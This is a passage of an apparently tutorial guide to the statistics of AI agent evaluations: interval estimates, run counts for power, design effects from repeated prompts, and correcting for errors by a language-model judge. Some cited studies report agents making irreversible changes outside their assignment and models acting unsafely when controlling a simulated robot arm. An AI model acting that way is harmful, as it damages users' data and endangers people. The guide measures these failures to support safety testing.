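In this example the trade-off still favours the looser rule. Out of 100 harmful changes like the one above, it catches about 37 more, and out of 100 harmless changes it wrongly flags fewer than three more. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is the better rule unless harmless changes outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to one. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio becomes about 140 to one. These ratios depend on the assumed harm rates, so a developer should repeat the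 calculation with harm rates and a weighting of the two mistakes that fit the product, and fix the threshold before the first run.

The developer can also respond to an alarm by investigating B instead of rejecting it, so a false alarm matters less. They can read the records of B's five harmful runs without waiting for a sixth. If the agent emailed card details each time because it was following a new sentence in the prompt, the developer has found a cause they could not have identified from the counts alone. If the five runs are unrelated to each other and to the changes in the prompt, chance remains a plausible explanation.

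## How many runs are needed?

After 50 runs of each prompt, the developer knows only that the new one raises the pass rate by between 2 and 36 points. Before the next comparison, the developer can calculate how many runs would give a clearer answer. Reporting how often one version passes requires a narrow interval for a single rate. Choosing between two versions usually takes many more runs, because the developer needs a high chance of detecting a difference that matters.

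### Planning for a narrow interval

The Wilson interval is widest when half of the runs pass, so a developer who can't predict the rate should plan for that case. Setting x = n/2 in the half-width formula from section 2 turns the expression under the square root into (n + z²)/4. This leaves

half-width = z/(2√(n + z²)),

which is 13.4 points at n = 50 and 9.6 at n = 100. Solving for n gives the number of runs for a chosen half-width h:

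n = z²/(4h²) − z².

A half-width of 10 points takes 93 runs, and one of 5 points takes 381.

A developer with a good guess at the rate needs fewer runs. Lu uses the Wald formula, n = z²p(1 − p)/h², where p is the expected rate and h is the half-width of the interval. At an expected rate of 50%, it gives only four more runs than Wilson's formula. For a half-width of 10 points, it gives 49 runs if the developer expects a rate of 85%, and 35 if they expect 10%.

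Lu warns that too wide an interval may be useless, but the acceptable width depends on the decision. Suppose the developer will release an agent only if its true pass rate is above 75%. If 45 of 50 runs pass, the Wilson interval is 78.6–95.7%. Although it is 17 points wide, it lies entirely above 75%, which is enough to support release. If 40 of 50 pass, the interval is 67.0–88.8%, which includes 75%. By the score-test equation, an observed rate of 80% excludes a true rate of 75% only when n exceeds z² × 0.75 × 0.25/0.05², or about 290 runs. An observed rate of 90% excludes it after about 32 runs.

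Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, also distinguishes estimating a score from deciding which of two agents is better. Huang replayed finished benchmarks to find the smallest share of tasks that would usually have led to the same conclusion as the full set. The target error rate was 5%, and up to a quarter of comparisons could end without a conclusion. Deciding which agent scored higher took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, 25% on tau-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite even 95% was not enough, but a smaller share was enough to decide whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points. Huang compared each partial run only with the finished benchmark, so these shares don't show whether a conclusion would hold on new tasks. They do support Huang's advice to decide first on the smallest improvement that would justify a switch.

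The figure of 290 runs also depends on exactly 80% of them passing. An agent with a true pass rate of 80% will score below that about half the time, and the interval will then include 75%. A power calculation accounts for this variation and shows that the developer needs about 560 runs for an 80% chance of excluding 75%.

### Planning to detect a difference

Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives the standard formula for the number of runs per version:

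n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates that the developer wants to tell apart, and p̄ is their average. The term with z₁ comes from the significance threshold. If both versions had the same true rate p̄, the variance of the observed gap would be 2p̄(1 − p̄)/n, and the gap would have to exceed z₁ = 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 0.05 level.

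The term with z₂ allows for the chance that the observed gap is smaller than the true one. When the rates differ, the observed gap varies around the true one with a variance of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so z₂ = 0.84 gives 80% power. For 90% power, z₂ is 1.28. The denominator is the square of the gap, so small differences take many runs to detect.

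For true pass rates of 60% and 80%, the formula gives (1.96 × √0.42 + 0.84 × √0.40)²/0.2² = 81.2, which rounds up to 82 runs per version. The developer's 50 runs per version were therefore too few to meet the usual standard, even for an improvement of 20 percentage points.

| True rates | Runs per version, 80% power | Runs per version, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates of 60% and 80% | 82 | 109 |
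| Pass rates of 50% and 60% | 388 | 519 |
| Pass rates of 80% and 90% | 199 | 266 |
| Pass rates of 80% and 85% | 906 | 1,212 |
| Harm rates of 5% and 10% | 435 | 582 |
| Harm rates of 1% and 2% | 2,319 | 3,103 |

The total number of runs is twice the number shown, so distinguishing 50% from 60% takes 776 runs. The last row is the most discouraging for safety work, because an increase in harm rate from 1% to 2% is serious, but 100 runs are far too few to detect it.

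The formula assumes the pooled z-test. Sabr Research checked the formula by simulating 40,000 comparisons between models with true rates of 85% and 87%, using the recommended 4,724 questions per model. The test detected the difference in 80.2% of the comparisons. Fisher's exact test is stricter, so telling 60% from 80% takes roughly 91 runs per version instead of 82.

Often the budget fixes n, and the developer needs to know what difference the test can detect. When both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n), or 10 percentage points at n = 50 and 7.1 at n = 100. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 28 points at n = 50 and 20 at n = 100.

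Smaller improvements usually go undetected. If a new prompt raises the true pass rate from 50% to 60%, the test detects it only about 17% of the time with 50 runs per version and 29% with 100. The few significant results also exaggerate the improvement, since with 50 runs per version the observed gap must reach about 20 points to be significant, twice the true gap.

Earlier runs of the old prompt can reduce the number of new runs needed, provided that the conditions haven't changed. The variance of the gap depends on the sum of 1/n for the two versions. If the developer already has 1,000 runs of the old prompt, about 241 runs of the new one give the same power as 388 of each. But if the old prompt has only 50 runs, no number of new runs is enough to detect a ten-point difference with 80% power, because the old prompt's standard error of 7.1 points keeps the minimum detectable difference at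 about 20 points.

Some published plans appear to need far fewer runs because they use "run" differently. The 9 and 36 runs that section 1 quoted from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* were complete passes through a 500-task benchmark, or 4,500 and 18,000 attempts per agent. For the same differences of two points and one point, Sabr Research gives 9,806 and 39,240 questions near a pass rate of 50%. The figures in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* are lower mainly because they include the variation between repeated passes through the same 500 tasks but not the variation from choosing those tasks.

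### Two thresholds that nearly coincide

Two 95% intervals of equal width separate when the observed gap reaches 2.77 standard errors of the difference (section 3). The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is 2.80 standard errors. These numbers are close by coincidence, so a design with 80% power to detect a difference does not have an 80% chance of separating the intervals. The 2.77 comes from adding the two intervals' half-widths, while the 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. For 90% power, that sum would be 3.24.

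The 2.77 applies to the gap that the developer observes, and the 2.80 to the true gap. Suppose the true pass rates are 40% and 60%, with 100 runs of each version. The observed gap will be above 20 points about half the time, so the intervals will separate in only about half of such comparisons. The significance test will detect a difference about 80% of the time because an observed gap of only about 14 points is enough.

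For an 80% chance that the intervals don't overlap, the true gap has to be 2.77 + 0.84 = 3.61 standard errors, or about 26 points with 100 runs per version. For the same true gap, a developer who requires non-overlapping intervals needs about two-thirds more runs than one who uses the test.

### Power calculated after the result

When a comparison isn't significant, evaluators sometimes put the observed rates into the power formula to find out whether the test was too small. The result adds no information to the p-value, because both depend only on z, the observed gap in standard errors. The calculated power is approximately the chance that a normal variable with mean z and standard deviation 1 exceeds 1.96.

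If power is calculated by assuming that the true difference equals the observed one, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a power of about 73%, 0.05 to 50%, and 0.20 to 25%. Every non-significant result therefore appears to have had less than about 50% power. In Tu's robotics study, the six-point gain had a p-value of 0.259, which would give a power of about 20%. That figure can't show whether the test missed a real gain or there was none to find, because it assumes a true gain of six points. Newcombe's interval is more useful because it shows that the data are compatible with anything from a 4.5-point loss to a 16.4-point gain.

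Calculating power after a study makes sense if the developer chooses the difference to detect on practical grounds and takes only the spread from the data. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) used 27 independent lines of revisions to examine whether language models can improve the program that runs them. The average change in score had a standard error of 2.29 points. Multiplying by 2.80 gives 6.4 points, the smallest average change that a future study of the same size would detect with 80% power. This calculation doesn't use the observed average change, so it provides information that the p-value doesn't.

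### Gaining power without new tasks

If both versions face the same prompts, the developer can plan for McNemar's test from section 4. Sabr Research gives the number of prompts as

n = [z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²)]²/δ²,

where δ is the true gap in pass rates and d is the share of prompts on which the versions' results differ. For a gap of 20 points and disagreement on 28% of prompts, the formula gives 53 prompts, compared with 82 runs per version without pairing. To tell 50% from 60%, a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results reduces the requirement from 388 to about 198. The developer has to guess d in advance, and a pilot or an earlier pair of versions can supply an estimate.

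In Sabr Research's example, detecting an improvement from 80% to 82% takes 6,039 questions without pairing. With pairing it takes 4,904 if the models agree on 75% of questions, and 1,372 if they agree on 93%.

The developer can also run each prompt several times and average the results. This takes more runs but no new tasks, which matters when tasks are expensive to write. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* includes both methods in one formula:

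δ = (z₁ + z₂)√((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n).

Here δ is the minimum detectable difference, n is the number of questions, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers models A and B give to each question. The σ² terms are the variance between a model's answers to the same question. The ω² term is the variance across questions in the difference between the two models' true success rates, and it is smaller when the same questions are hard for both models. Averaging more answers per question reduces the σ² terms but not the ω² term.

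In the paper's example, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. The example mistakenly sets ω² to 1/9. Its own assumptions give 1/12, which lowers these figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points. With either value, collecting ten answers per question helps much less than using ten times as many questions. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would require the same number of answers per model and detect a difference of about 4.1 points. A developer with plenty of tasks should therefore add new tasks before repeating any.

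*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the gains from pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For typical models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs an observed gap of 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 1.4 times these significance thresholds. That is about 15 points for an unpaired comparison, which matches Sabr Research's calculation for the same test.

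*Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) ran 30 tasks five times under each condition and compared the conditions task by task. It reports 80% power to detect differences of 8.3 to 16.0 percentage points, depending on the model and the comparison. With 150 independent, unpaired runs per condition, the smallest difference detectable at the same power would be about 16 points near a pass rate of 50%. Comparing repeated runs task by task was therefore anywhere from slightly more sensitive to almost twice as sensitive, though the paper acknowledges that it could not detect differences of one or two points.

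Averaging can also be a poor use of money. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* estimates that evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more. Even unlimited repeats would have lowered the minimum detectable change only from 6.4 points to about 5.9, because most of the variation came from differences between the 27 lines of revisions. Section 7 discusses the value of repeated attempts.

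When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token (a unit of text), *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends scoring the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the randomness of the answer without extra runs. This doesn't work for agents, whose results depend on long sequences of actions. The paper advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, just to reduce variance. Doing so changes the system under test, and it can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which averaging repeated answers doesn't reduce.

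### Enough runs to see a failure once

A developer may not need to measure or compare failure rates, only to see a failure if the system is prone to it. The formula for clean runs in section 5 gives the number of runs needed. For example, if a task fails in 25% of runs, 11 runs are enough to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. *evalpower*, a free Python library, does this calculation from a table of pass/fail counts. According to its documentation, it doesn't test whether two models differ.

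The library grew out of *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), which measured how often a single run misses a failure that more runs reveal. Nine language models worked as agents on 20 office tasks, usually 8 or 16 times per task. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded any irreversible change outside the agent's assignment as damage. The main result covers 13 model-task pairs in which at least one of eight runs caused damage. On average, a single run of such a pair showed no damage 80% of the time.

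No pair caused damage in every run. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run would miss the damage 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

The 80% figure is less general than it looks, because Khurdi wrote the tasks so that damage would occur in some runs but not all, and calibrated them on the same four models that produced the 13 pairs. On three models held out for confirmation, the miss rate was 57.5%, or 49.4% when pairs are weighted by their number of damaging runs. Both rates come from only five pairs, although the plan required eight. However, counting only pairs that failed at least once biases the miss rate downward. A pair with a true damage rate of 5% has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in eight runs, so the average leaves out many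 of the pairs that a single run is most likely to miss.

Khurdi concludes that testing before release cannot certify an agent that takes actions, and that safeguards should check every irreversible step as it happens. The evidence supports the first claim for tests with one run per task, but it is weaker for larger tests, because 50 runs of the Opus 4.6 task would almost certainly have revealed the damage.

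Those 50 runs would all have to be on the same task, though. If the developer gives the agent 50 different prompts once each, and one of them causes damage in 16% of attempts while the rest are safe, the test has an 84% chance of finding nothing. The overall harm rate is about 0.3%, so the Wilson upper limit of 7.1% is correct, but the developer cannot learn from it that one prompt is much more dangerous than the others. A developer who knows which tasks could do the most damage should run each of them many times.

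## Are 100 runs really 100 independent observations?

The calculations so far treat every run as independent. A developer can reach 100 runs by giving the agent 100 different task prompts once each, or ten task prompts ten times each. An agent that fails a prompt on the first attempt will probably fail it again, so nine more attempts reveal little about how it handles other prompts. Wilson's formula uses only the number of passes and the number of runs, so it gives both designs the same interval if their pass counts match.

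### The design effect

The correlation between two runs of the same prompt, written ρ, measures how similar their results are. At ρ = 0, two runs of one prompt are no more alike than runs of two different prompts, and at ρ = 1 every run of a prompt gives the same result. With a pass rate of 80% and ρ = 0.3, an agent that has passed a prompt once has an 86% chance of passing it again, compared with 56% after a failure.

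A single run has variance p(1 − p). A share ρ of this comes from differences between prompts, and the rest comes from variation between runs of the same prompt. With k prompts and m runs of each, there are n = km runs in total. Averaging divides the variance between prompts by k but divides the variance within prompts by km, so the variance of the observed rate is

p(1 − p) × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)] = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

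The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 100 runs carry as much information as about 27 independent runs.

| How the 100 runs are made | Effective size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective size, ρ = 0.3 | Effective size, ρ = 0.5 |
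|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, once each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 prompts, twice each | 91 | 77 | 67 |
| 20 prompts, 5 times each | 71 | 45 | 33 |
| 10 prompts, 10 times each | 53 | 27 | 18 |
| 1 prompt, 100 times | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose version B passes 80 of 100 runs. The Wilson interval is 71.1–86.7% if the runs are independent. With an effective sample size of 27, it is 61.7–90.9%, which is wider than the interval from 50 independent runs. If version A passes 60 of 100 runs and each version has its own ten prompts, the same adjustment raises the p-value for the difference between them from 0.002 to about 0.11.

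Repeating the same prompts can't make up for having few of them, because the effective sample size never exceeds k/ρ, however large m becomes. For ten prompts at ρ = 0.3, that limit is about 33.

Even 100 differently worded prompts can give dependent results. If the developer writes ten scenarios and rewords each one ten times, the scenario replaces the prompt in the formula. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. A difficult passage lowers the score on all of its questions.

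### A fixed set of prompts, or prompts in general?

Whether the repeats count as extra evidence depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose the agent runs ten prompts ten times each, always passing five of them and always failing the other five. It passes 50 of 100 runs, and the Wilson interval is 40.4–59.6%.

If the developer cares only about these ten prompts, that interval is too wide. The agent passes half of them, and repeating the whole test would almost certainly give about 50 passes again. Ten attempts at each prompt may have missed some rare exceptions, but 50 passes in a row put the failure rate on the first group below about 7%, by the calculation in section 5. By the same calculation, the pass rate on the second group is below about 7%. Each group makes up half of the test, so the true pass rate for the set is within about four points of 50%.

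If the developer wants to know how the agent will do on users' prompts in general, the same interval is too narrow. The test sampled only ten prompts, and the agent can do five of them. The correlation between runs of the same prompt is 1, so the effective sample size is 10, and the Wilson interval for 5 of 10 is 23.7–76.3%.

NIST's *AI 800-3* (February 2026) names these two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The publication analyses 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Both results would be correct, but if a report gave only "accuracy", readers could not tell which kind it meant.

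Most product decisions concern generalised accuracy, because users will send prompts that the developer never tested. Benchmark accuracy is the better target when the specific tasks tested are the ones that matter, such as ten workflows that must keep working after every update. Wang's example of this second case is a driving theory test with published questions.

Estimating generalised accuracy also requires prompts that represent the ones users will send. If the developer picked the ten hardest cases from its support inbox, the result won't estimate performance for ordinary users, whichever interval is used.

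### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang uses the term prediction noise for the variation between a model's answers to the same question, and data noise for the variation that comes from having sampled one set of questions instead of another. The two variances add up to the total:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

The correlation ρ in the design effect is the data variance divided by the total variance. Rerunning the same questions measures only the prediction noise, so a score that barely changes between repeats may still be far from the score on new questions.

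Wang finds that a model's success rates on individual questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average score. In this distribution, many questions have success rates close to 0% or 100%, and half of the variance in outcomes is between questions, so ρ = 0.5. Ten runs of each of ten questions would then give about as much information as 18 independent runs.

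The average score doesn't determine the correlation, though. NIST separated variation between runs of the same problem from variation between problems on a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on a task that asks whether a logical argument is valid. They were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. Repeated runs of the same problems would therefore add less information about the table task than about the logic task.

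When two versions answer the same questions, much of the shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores (section 4). Wang measured the remaining variation with an "all-pairs paired method", which calculates the variance of the question-by-question score difference for every pair of models on a benchmark. Where there are several answers per question, the method also splits this variance into prediction noise and data noise. The analysis used millions of individual results.

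The paired prediction noise was usually larger than the paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems where each model answered every problem about 1,000 times, the data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise, measured as standard errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and found that the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per question there would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

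Repeated runs are therefore much more useful for comparing versions than for measuring one version's rate. Variances are squared standard errors, so on MATH500 the data noise made up less than a fifth of the paired variance. With ten runs per question, the design effect for the gap would be below 2.8 on MATH500 and 1.2 at the SWE-bench ratio, compared with 5.5 for a single rate at ρ = 0.5. Two system prompts for the same agent may resemble those two closely related models, but if the new prompt helps with some tasks and hurts with others, the data noise will be larger.

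Wang also found that, for models with similar scores, the total standard error of the paired gap was close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of questions, each answered once by each model. With 100 questions and scores near 50%, this is about 5 points, compared with 7.1 points for unpaired runs.

The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature to make the runs more consistent may therefore not reduce the total noise (see section 6). All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for harm rates, especially if a few prompts cause most of the harm.

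### Clustered simulations

Bowyer and colleagues simulated what happens when an evaluator ignores the grouping of questions into tasks. In their simulation, all questions within a task share a success rate, which varies from task to task around the model's overall rate. A parameter d controls this variation, and the correlation within a task is 1/(d + 1). They drew d from a distribution with a mean of 1, which gives a strong average correlation of about 0.6.

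The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of results from the same task:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ).

N is the number of questions, y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and ȳ is the overall pass rate. The sum covers all pairs of different questions i and j within the same task, counting each pair in both orders. If two results are both above ȳ or both below it, the product of their differences from ȳ is positive and the standard error grows.

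This correction was not enough in small samples. Of the methods tested, including Wilson's, only a Bayesian model that represented the tasks explicitly had correct coverage at every sample size. The clustered standard error depends on an estimate of the variation between tasks, which is poor with only five or ten tasks. Like the standard error in the Wald interval, it also drops to zero when every run passes.

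The Bayesian model had an advantage because it assumed the same process that had generated the data. Real tasks won't follow that process exactly, so its coverage will probably be worse on real evaluations. The failure of the methods that ignored the tasks generalises more readily, because it follows from the design effect.

### Three studies with repeated prompts

In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) audited which brands AI assistants recommend to business customers and consumers. They made about 37,000 runs with 215 prompts and checked each answer for brands from a catalogue of 533. The Wilson intervals in their main tables count each pair of run and brand as a separate observation. One OpenAI model recommended the best-known brands 29.4% of the time once they had surfaced, with an interval of 28.9–29.9%.

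Jack and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that Wilson intervals are too narrow when observations from the same prompt are alike. A reader could easily miss this, because the introduction cites the Wilson intervals as a reason to call the numbers conservative.

A follow-up with 50 prompts and 15 runs of each per model used a cluster bootstrap instead. This works like the ordinary bootstrap in section 2, but each of the 1,000 new samples draws 50 prompts from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each prompt together. For the same OpenAI model, the best-known brands appeared in 3.7% of the combinations, with an interval of 2.9–4.6%.

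If the catalogue's five tiers of brands are equally large, the 3.7% is based on about 80,000 combinations. A Wilson interval that treated these as independent would extend only about 0.13 percentage points either side, instead of 0.85. By a rough calculation, a correlation of less than 0.03 between observations from the same prompt would explain the difference. Such a weak correlation matters because the design effect multiplies it by m − 1, where m is the number of observations per prompt, here about 1,600.

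The follow-up also shows the benefit of using the same prompts for every model. The clustered intervals for two generations of OpenAI's model, 3.0–4.7% and 3.5–5.3%, overlap over about two-thirds of their length. But the interval for the difference between the two generations is 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points, which excludes zero.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models carry out ordinary instructions that are dangerous in context, such as moving a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Six models ran each of eleven tasks ten times in every setting, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The models acted unsafely in 14% of the chat episodes and 47% of the simulator episodes.

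Treating the roughly 1,300 episodes as independent would give an interval of about 28 to 38 points for that difference of 33. Alt bootstrapped over the eleven tasks instead and got 22 to 43 points. This interval is wider because the increase varied between tasks. Unsafe episodes on the knife task rose from 1 of 60 in chat to 35 of 60 in the simulator, but on a task about clearing away chemicals they rose only from 2 to 3.

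Alt also used a sign-flip test. If the setting made no difference, each task's rate would be equally likely to rise or fall. Eleven tasks have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible patterns of rises and falls, and all eleven rates rose. Only that pattern and its opposite, in which all eleven fall, are this extreme, so the p-value is 2/2,048, or about 0.001. The evidence for the overall increase is therefore strong even with eleven observations. The evidence for the individual steps between settings was much weaker, and only the change from a written scene to an image was statistically significant.

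*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a single scenario, in which a distressed user reports an injury after a fight. It used voice apps, text apps and direct programming access (the API), with 30 runs for each of the 12 combinations. Every model told the user to seek medical care in all 30 text runs. In the voice app, Grok did so in only 10 of 30 runs (Wilson interval 19–51%).

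That interval is appropriate for this scenario. Lee and colleagues write that their intervals do not support conclusions about the models across scenarios. With only one scenario, the data cannot show how much results vary between scenarios, so no statistical method could widen the interval to account for that variation. Even within the scenario, the API runs used only two voice recordings, played 15 times each.

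One scenario is still enough to disprove a general rule, and Grok's result counts against the claim that a safety test in a text app always predicts behaviour in the matching voice app. But the study can't show how often text and voice behaviour differ, or which models protect distressed users best on average.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even 100 independent prompts can give a misleading harm rate if the grading is wrong. Large evaluations often use another language model as a judge. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs it doesn't flag. A judge with 97% specificity will flag about three of every 100 harmless runs. If the true harm rate is 1% and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, 100 runs will produce about four flags on average, and about one of them will be a real harm.

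The expected share of flagged runs, q, combines correct flags and false alarms:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for the true harm rate p gives a correction that epidemiologists know as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flagged five of version B's 50 runs. The corrected harm rate is (0.10 − 0.03)/0.87, or 8.0%. Applying the same formula to the ends of the Wilson interval changes it from 4.3–21.4% to 1.5–21.1%. The interval becomes wider because the correction divides by 0.87. For version A, which had no flags, the formula gives −3.4%, which the developer would report as zero. A judge with 97% specificity would flag none of 50 harmless runs only 22% of the time, so A's result is weak evidence that the specificity is higher than 97%.

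This calculation treats the judge's error rates as known, but the developer has to estimate them from runs that people have labelled. Suppose the judge flagged 3 of 100 runs that people labelled harmless and 45 of 50 that they labelled harmful. The 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 1.0–8.5%. At 8.5%, the corrected harm rate for version B would be 1.9% instead of 8.0%.

The uncertainty about the judge adds to the sampling error:

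Var(p) ≈ [Var(q) + p² × Var(sensitivity) + (1 − p)² × Var(specificity)]/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

In this example, the standard error is 5.2 points. It would be 4.9 if the judge's error rates were known exactly, and it was 4.2 before any correction. At 50 runs, uncertainty about the judge's error rates therefore adds little. But more test runs reduce only Var(q), so even with unlimited runs the standard error would still be about 1.8 points. Reducing it further would take more labelled examples. For rare harms, p is small and 1 − p is close to 1, so nearly all of this remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, and labelling mainly harmless runs would reduce it most.

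A judge can have a high overall agreement rate and still be poor at identifying harm. Alt labelled 50 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 48 of them, or 96%. But the judge had called only three of the 50 answers unsafe, and Alt disagreed with two of those. With one of three correct, the Wilson interval for the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct is 6–79%. Alt acknowledges that the check reveals little about those verdicts.

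The main finding of *SayDo* probably holds despite this problem. The judge scored only the single-answer settings, including chat, while a program scored the simulator episodes from the state of the simulated world. If the judge's "unsafe" verdicts include many false alarms, the true chat rate is below 14% and the gap is larger than 33 points.

Both disputed verdicts came from the same task, about lighting a candle near a curtain, so judge errors can be clustered too. A judge that misreads one prompt in ten may wrongly flag nearly every run of that prompt and almost no runs of the others. The labelled sample should therefore cover all the prompts.

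When the developer compares two versions, false alarms cancel out on average if the judge is equally accurate for both. The observed gap in harm rates is then the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.87 in the example. The developer should check that the accuracy is equal. If the new system prompt makes the agent write longer warnings about danger, for instance, the judge might mistake the warnings for harmful content and flag more of its harmless runs.

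Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Jack and colleagues counted a brand only if two language models both found it in the answer, and they accepted that this would undercount. The two judges' lists of recommended brands overlapped by only about two-thirds. With 50 or 100 runs, people can usually read every run flagged for harm, which removes most false alarms without any formula. They would also need to read a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate how many harms the judge misses.

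### Which method fits which design?

Suppose version B passes 80 of 100 runs, with ten runs on each of ten prompts, and the prompts pass 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3 times. The variance of the ten pass rates is 0.062, but part of that is prediction noise, because ten runs don't measure a prompt's rate exactly. Subtracting the noise leaves a data variance of 0.051 out of a total of 0.166, so ρ is about 0.30. Wang shows that this subtraction is essential when each question has few repeats. Without it, estimates of the paired data variance on MATH500 from five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

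| Target and method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, treating all 100 runs as independent | 71–87% |
| These ten prompts only, using variation within prompts | 73–87% |
| Prompts in general, Wilson with an effective size of 27 | 62–91% |
| Prompts in general, cluster bootstrap | about 64–93% |

For the fixed set, the ordinary Wilson interval is only slightly too wide, so a developer could use it with little loss of precision. For prompts in general, it is about half as wide as it should be.

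If the developer runs each prompt once and the prompts are independent, the Wilson interval is the right choice for generalised accuracy. It also works for a single prompt run many times, as long as the developer makes no claims about other prompts. In either case, runs made on one day or through one provider can still share influences that the interval doesn't account for (section 8).

With repeated runs of a few dozen prompts or more, the cluster bootstrap is a good default. It needs no assumption about how difficulty varies, and it works for differences between versions as well as for single rates. With only ten prompts, its intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow, because ten prompts rarely include the full range of difficulty. For this reason, Alt checked the intervals from eleven tasks against a more conservative method.

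A hierarchical model is more suitable when there are few prompts, unequal numbers of runs, or several layers of grouping, such as runs within prompts within languages. The usual form for pass/fail results, a generalised linear mixed model, gives each prompt its own difficulty and assumes the difficulties follow a bell curve. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used such a model to analyse repeated runs of prompts under several conditions. In NIST's comparison, mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than methods without a model, but they required more assumptions about the data.

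A model in which prompts differ only in difficulty assumes that switching versions has the same effect, in log-odds, on every prompt. If the new version helps with some prompts and hurts with others, the interval for the difference will be too narrow to apply to prompts in general. The developer should then let the effect vary by prompt as well.

McNemar's test, recommended in section 4 for paired prompts, needs one result per prompt from each version. If each prompt is run several times, the developer should average each version's results on every prompt, subtract one average from the other, and apply the sign-flip test or the bootstrap to the differences. The sign-flip test needs at least six prompts to produce a p-value below 0.05. With five there are only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, no matter how many times the developer runs each prompt.

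## What does one confirmation at 100 runs add, and what would count as replication?

After 50 runs of each version, the developer has a 20-point gap in pass rates, with a p-value of 0.029. Suppose the budget allows a second round. The developer can pool the new runs with the old ones, which makes them a top-up, or analyze them separately, which makes them a confirmation run. The same new runs can look like solid support when pooled and almost none when analyzed alone. In both cases the task prompts, the judge and the model stay the same, so the second round mainly tests whether the first gap was luck. A replication also varies the conditions under which the claim should hold.

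### Topping up or starting afresh

Suppose the developer runs each version another 50 times, and version A passes 34 runs and version B passes 37. Adding the 30 and 40 passes from the first 50 runs brings the totals to 64 and 77 out of 100. The pooled z-test gives a p-value of 0.044, and Newcombe's interval for the difference in pass rates is 0.4 to 25.1 percentage points. The developer might announce that the improvement held up at 100 runs.

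The new runs hardly support that claim. On their own they show a gap of six points, which is 0.66 standard errors (p = 0.51). Ten of B's 13 extra passes come from the first round, which the developer already knew about. The new runs are consistent with both the first round's 20-point gap and no gap at all, since their interval runs from −11.6 to 23.1 points.

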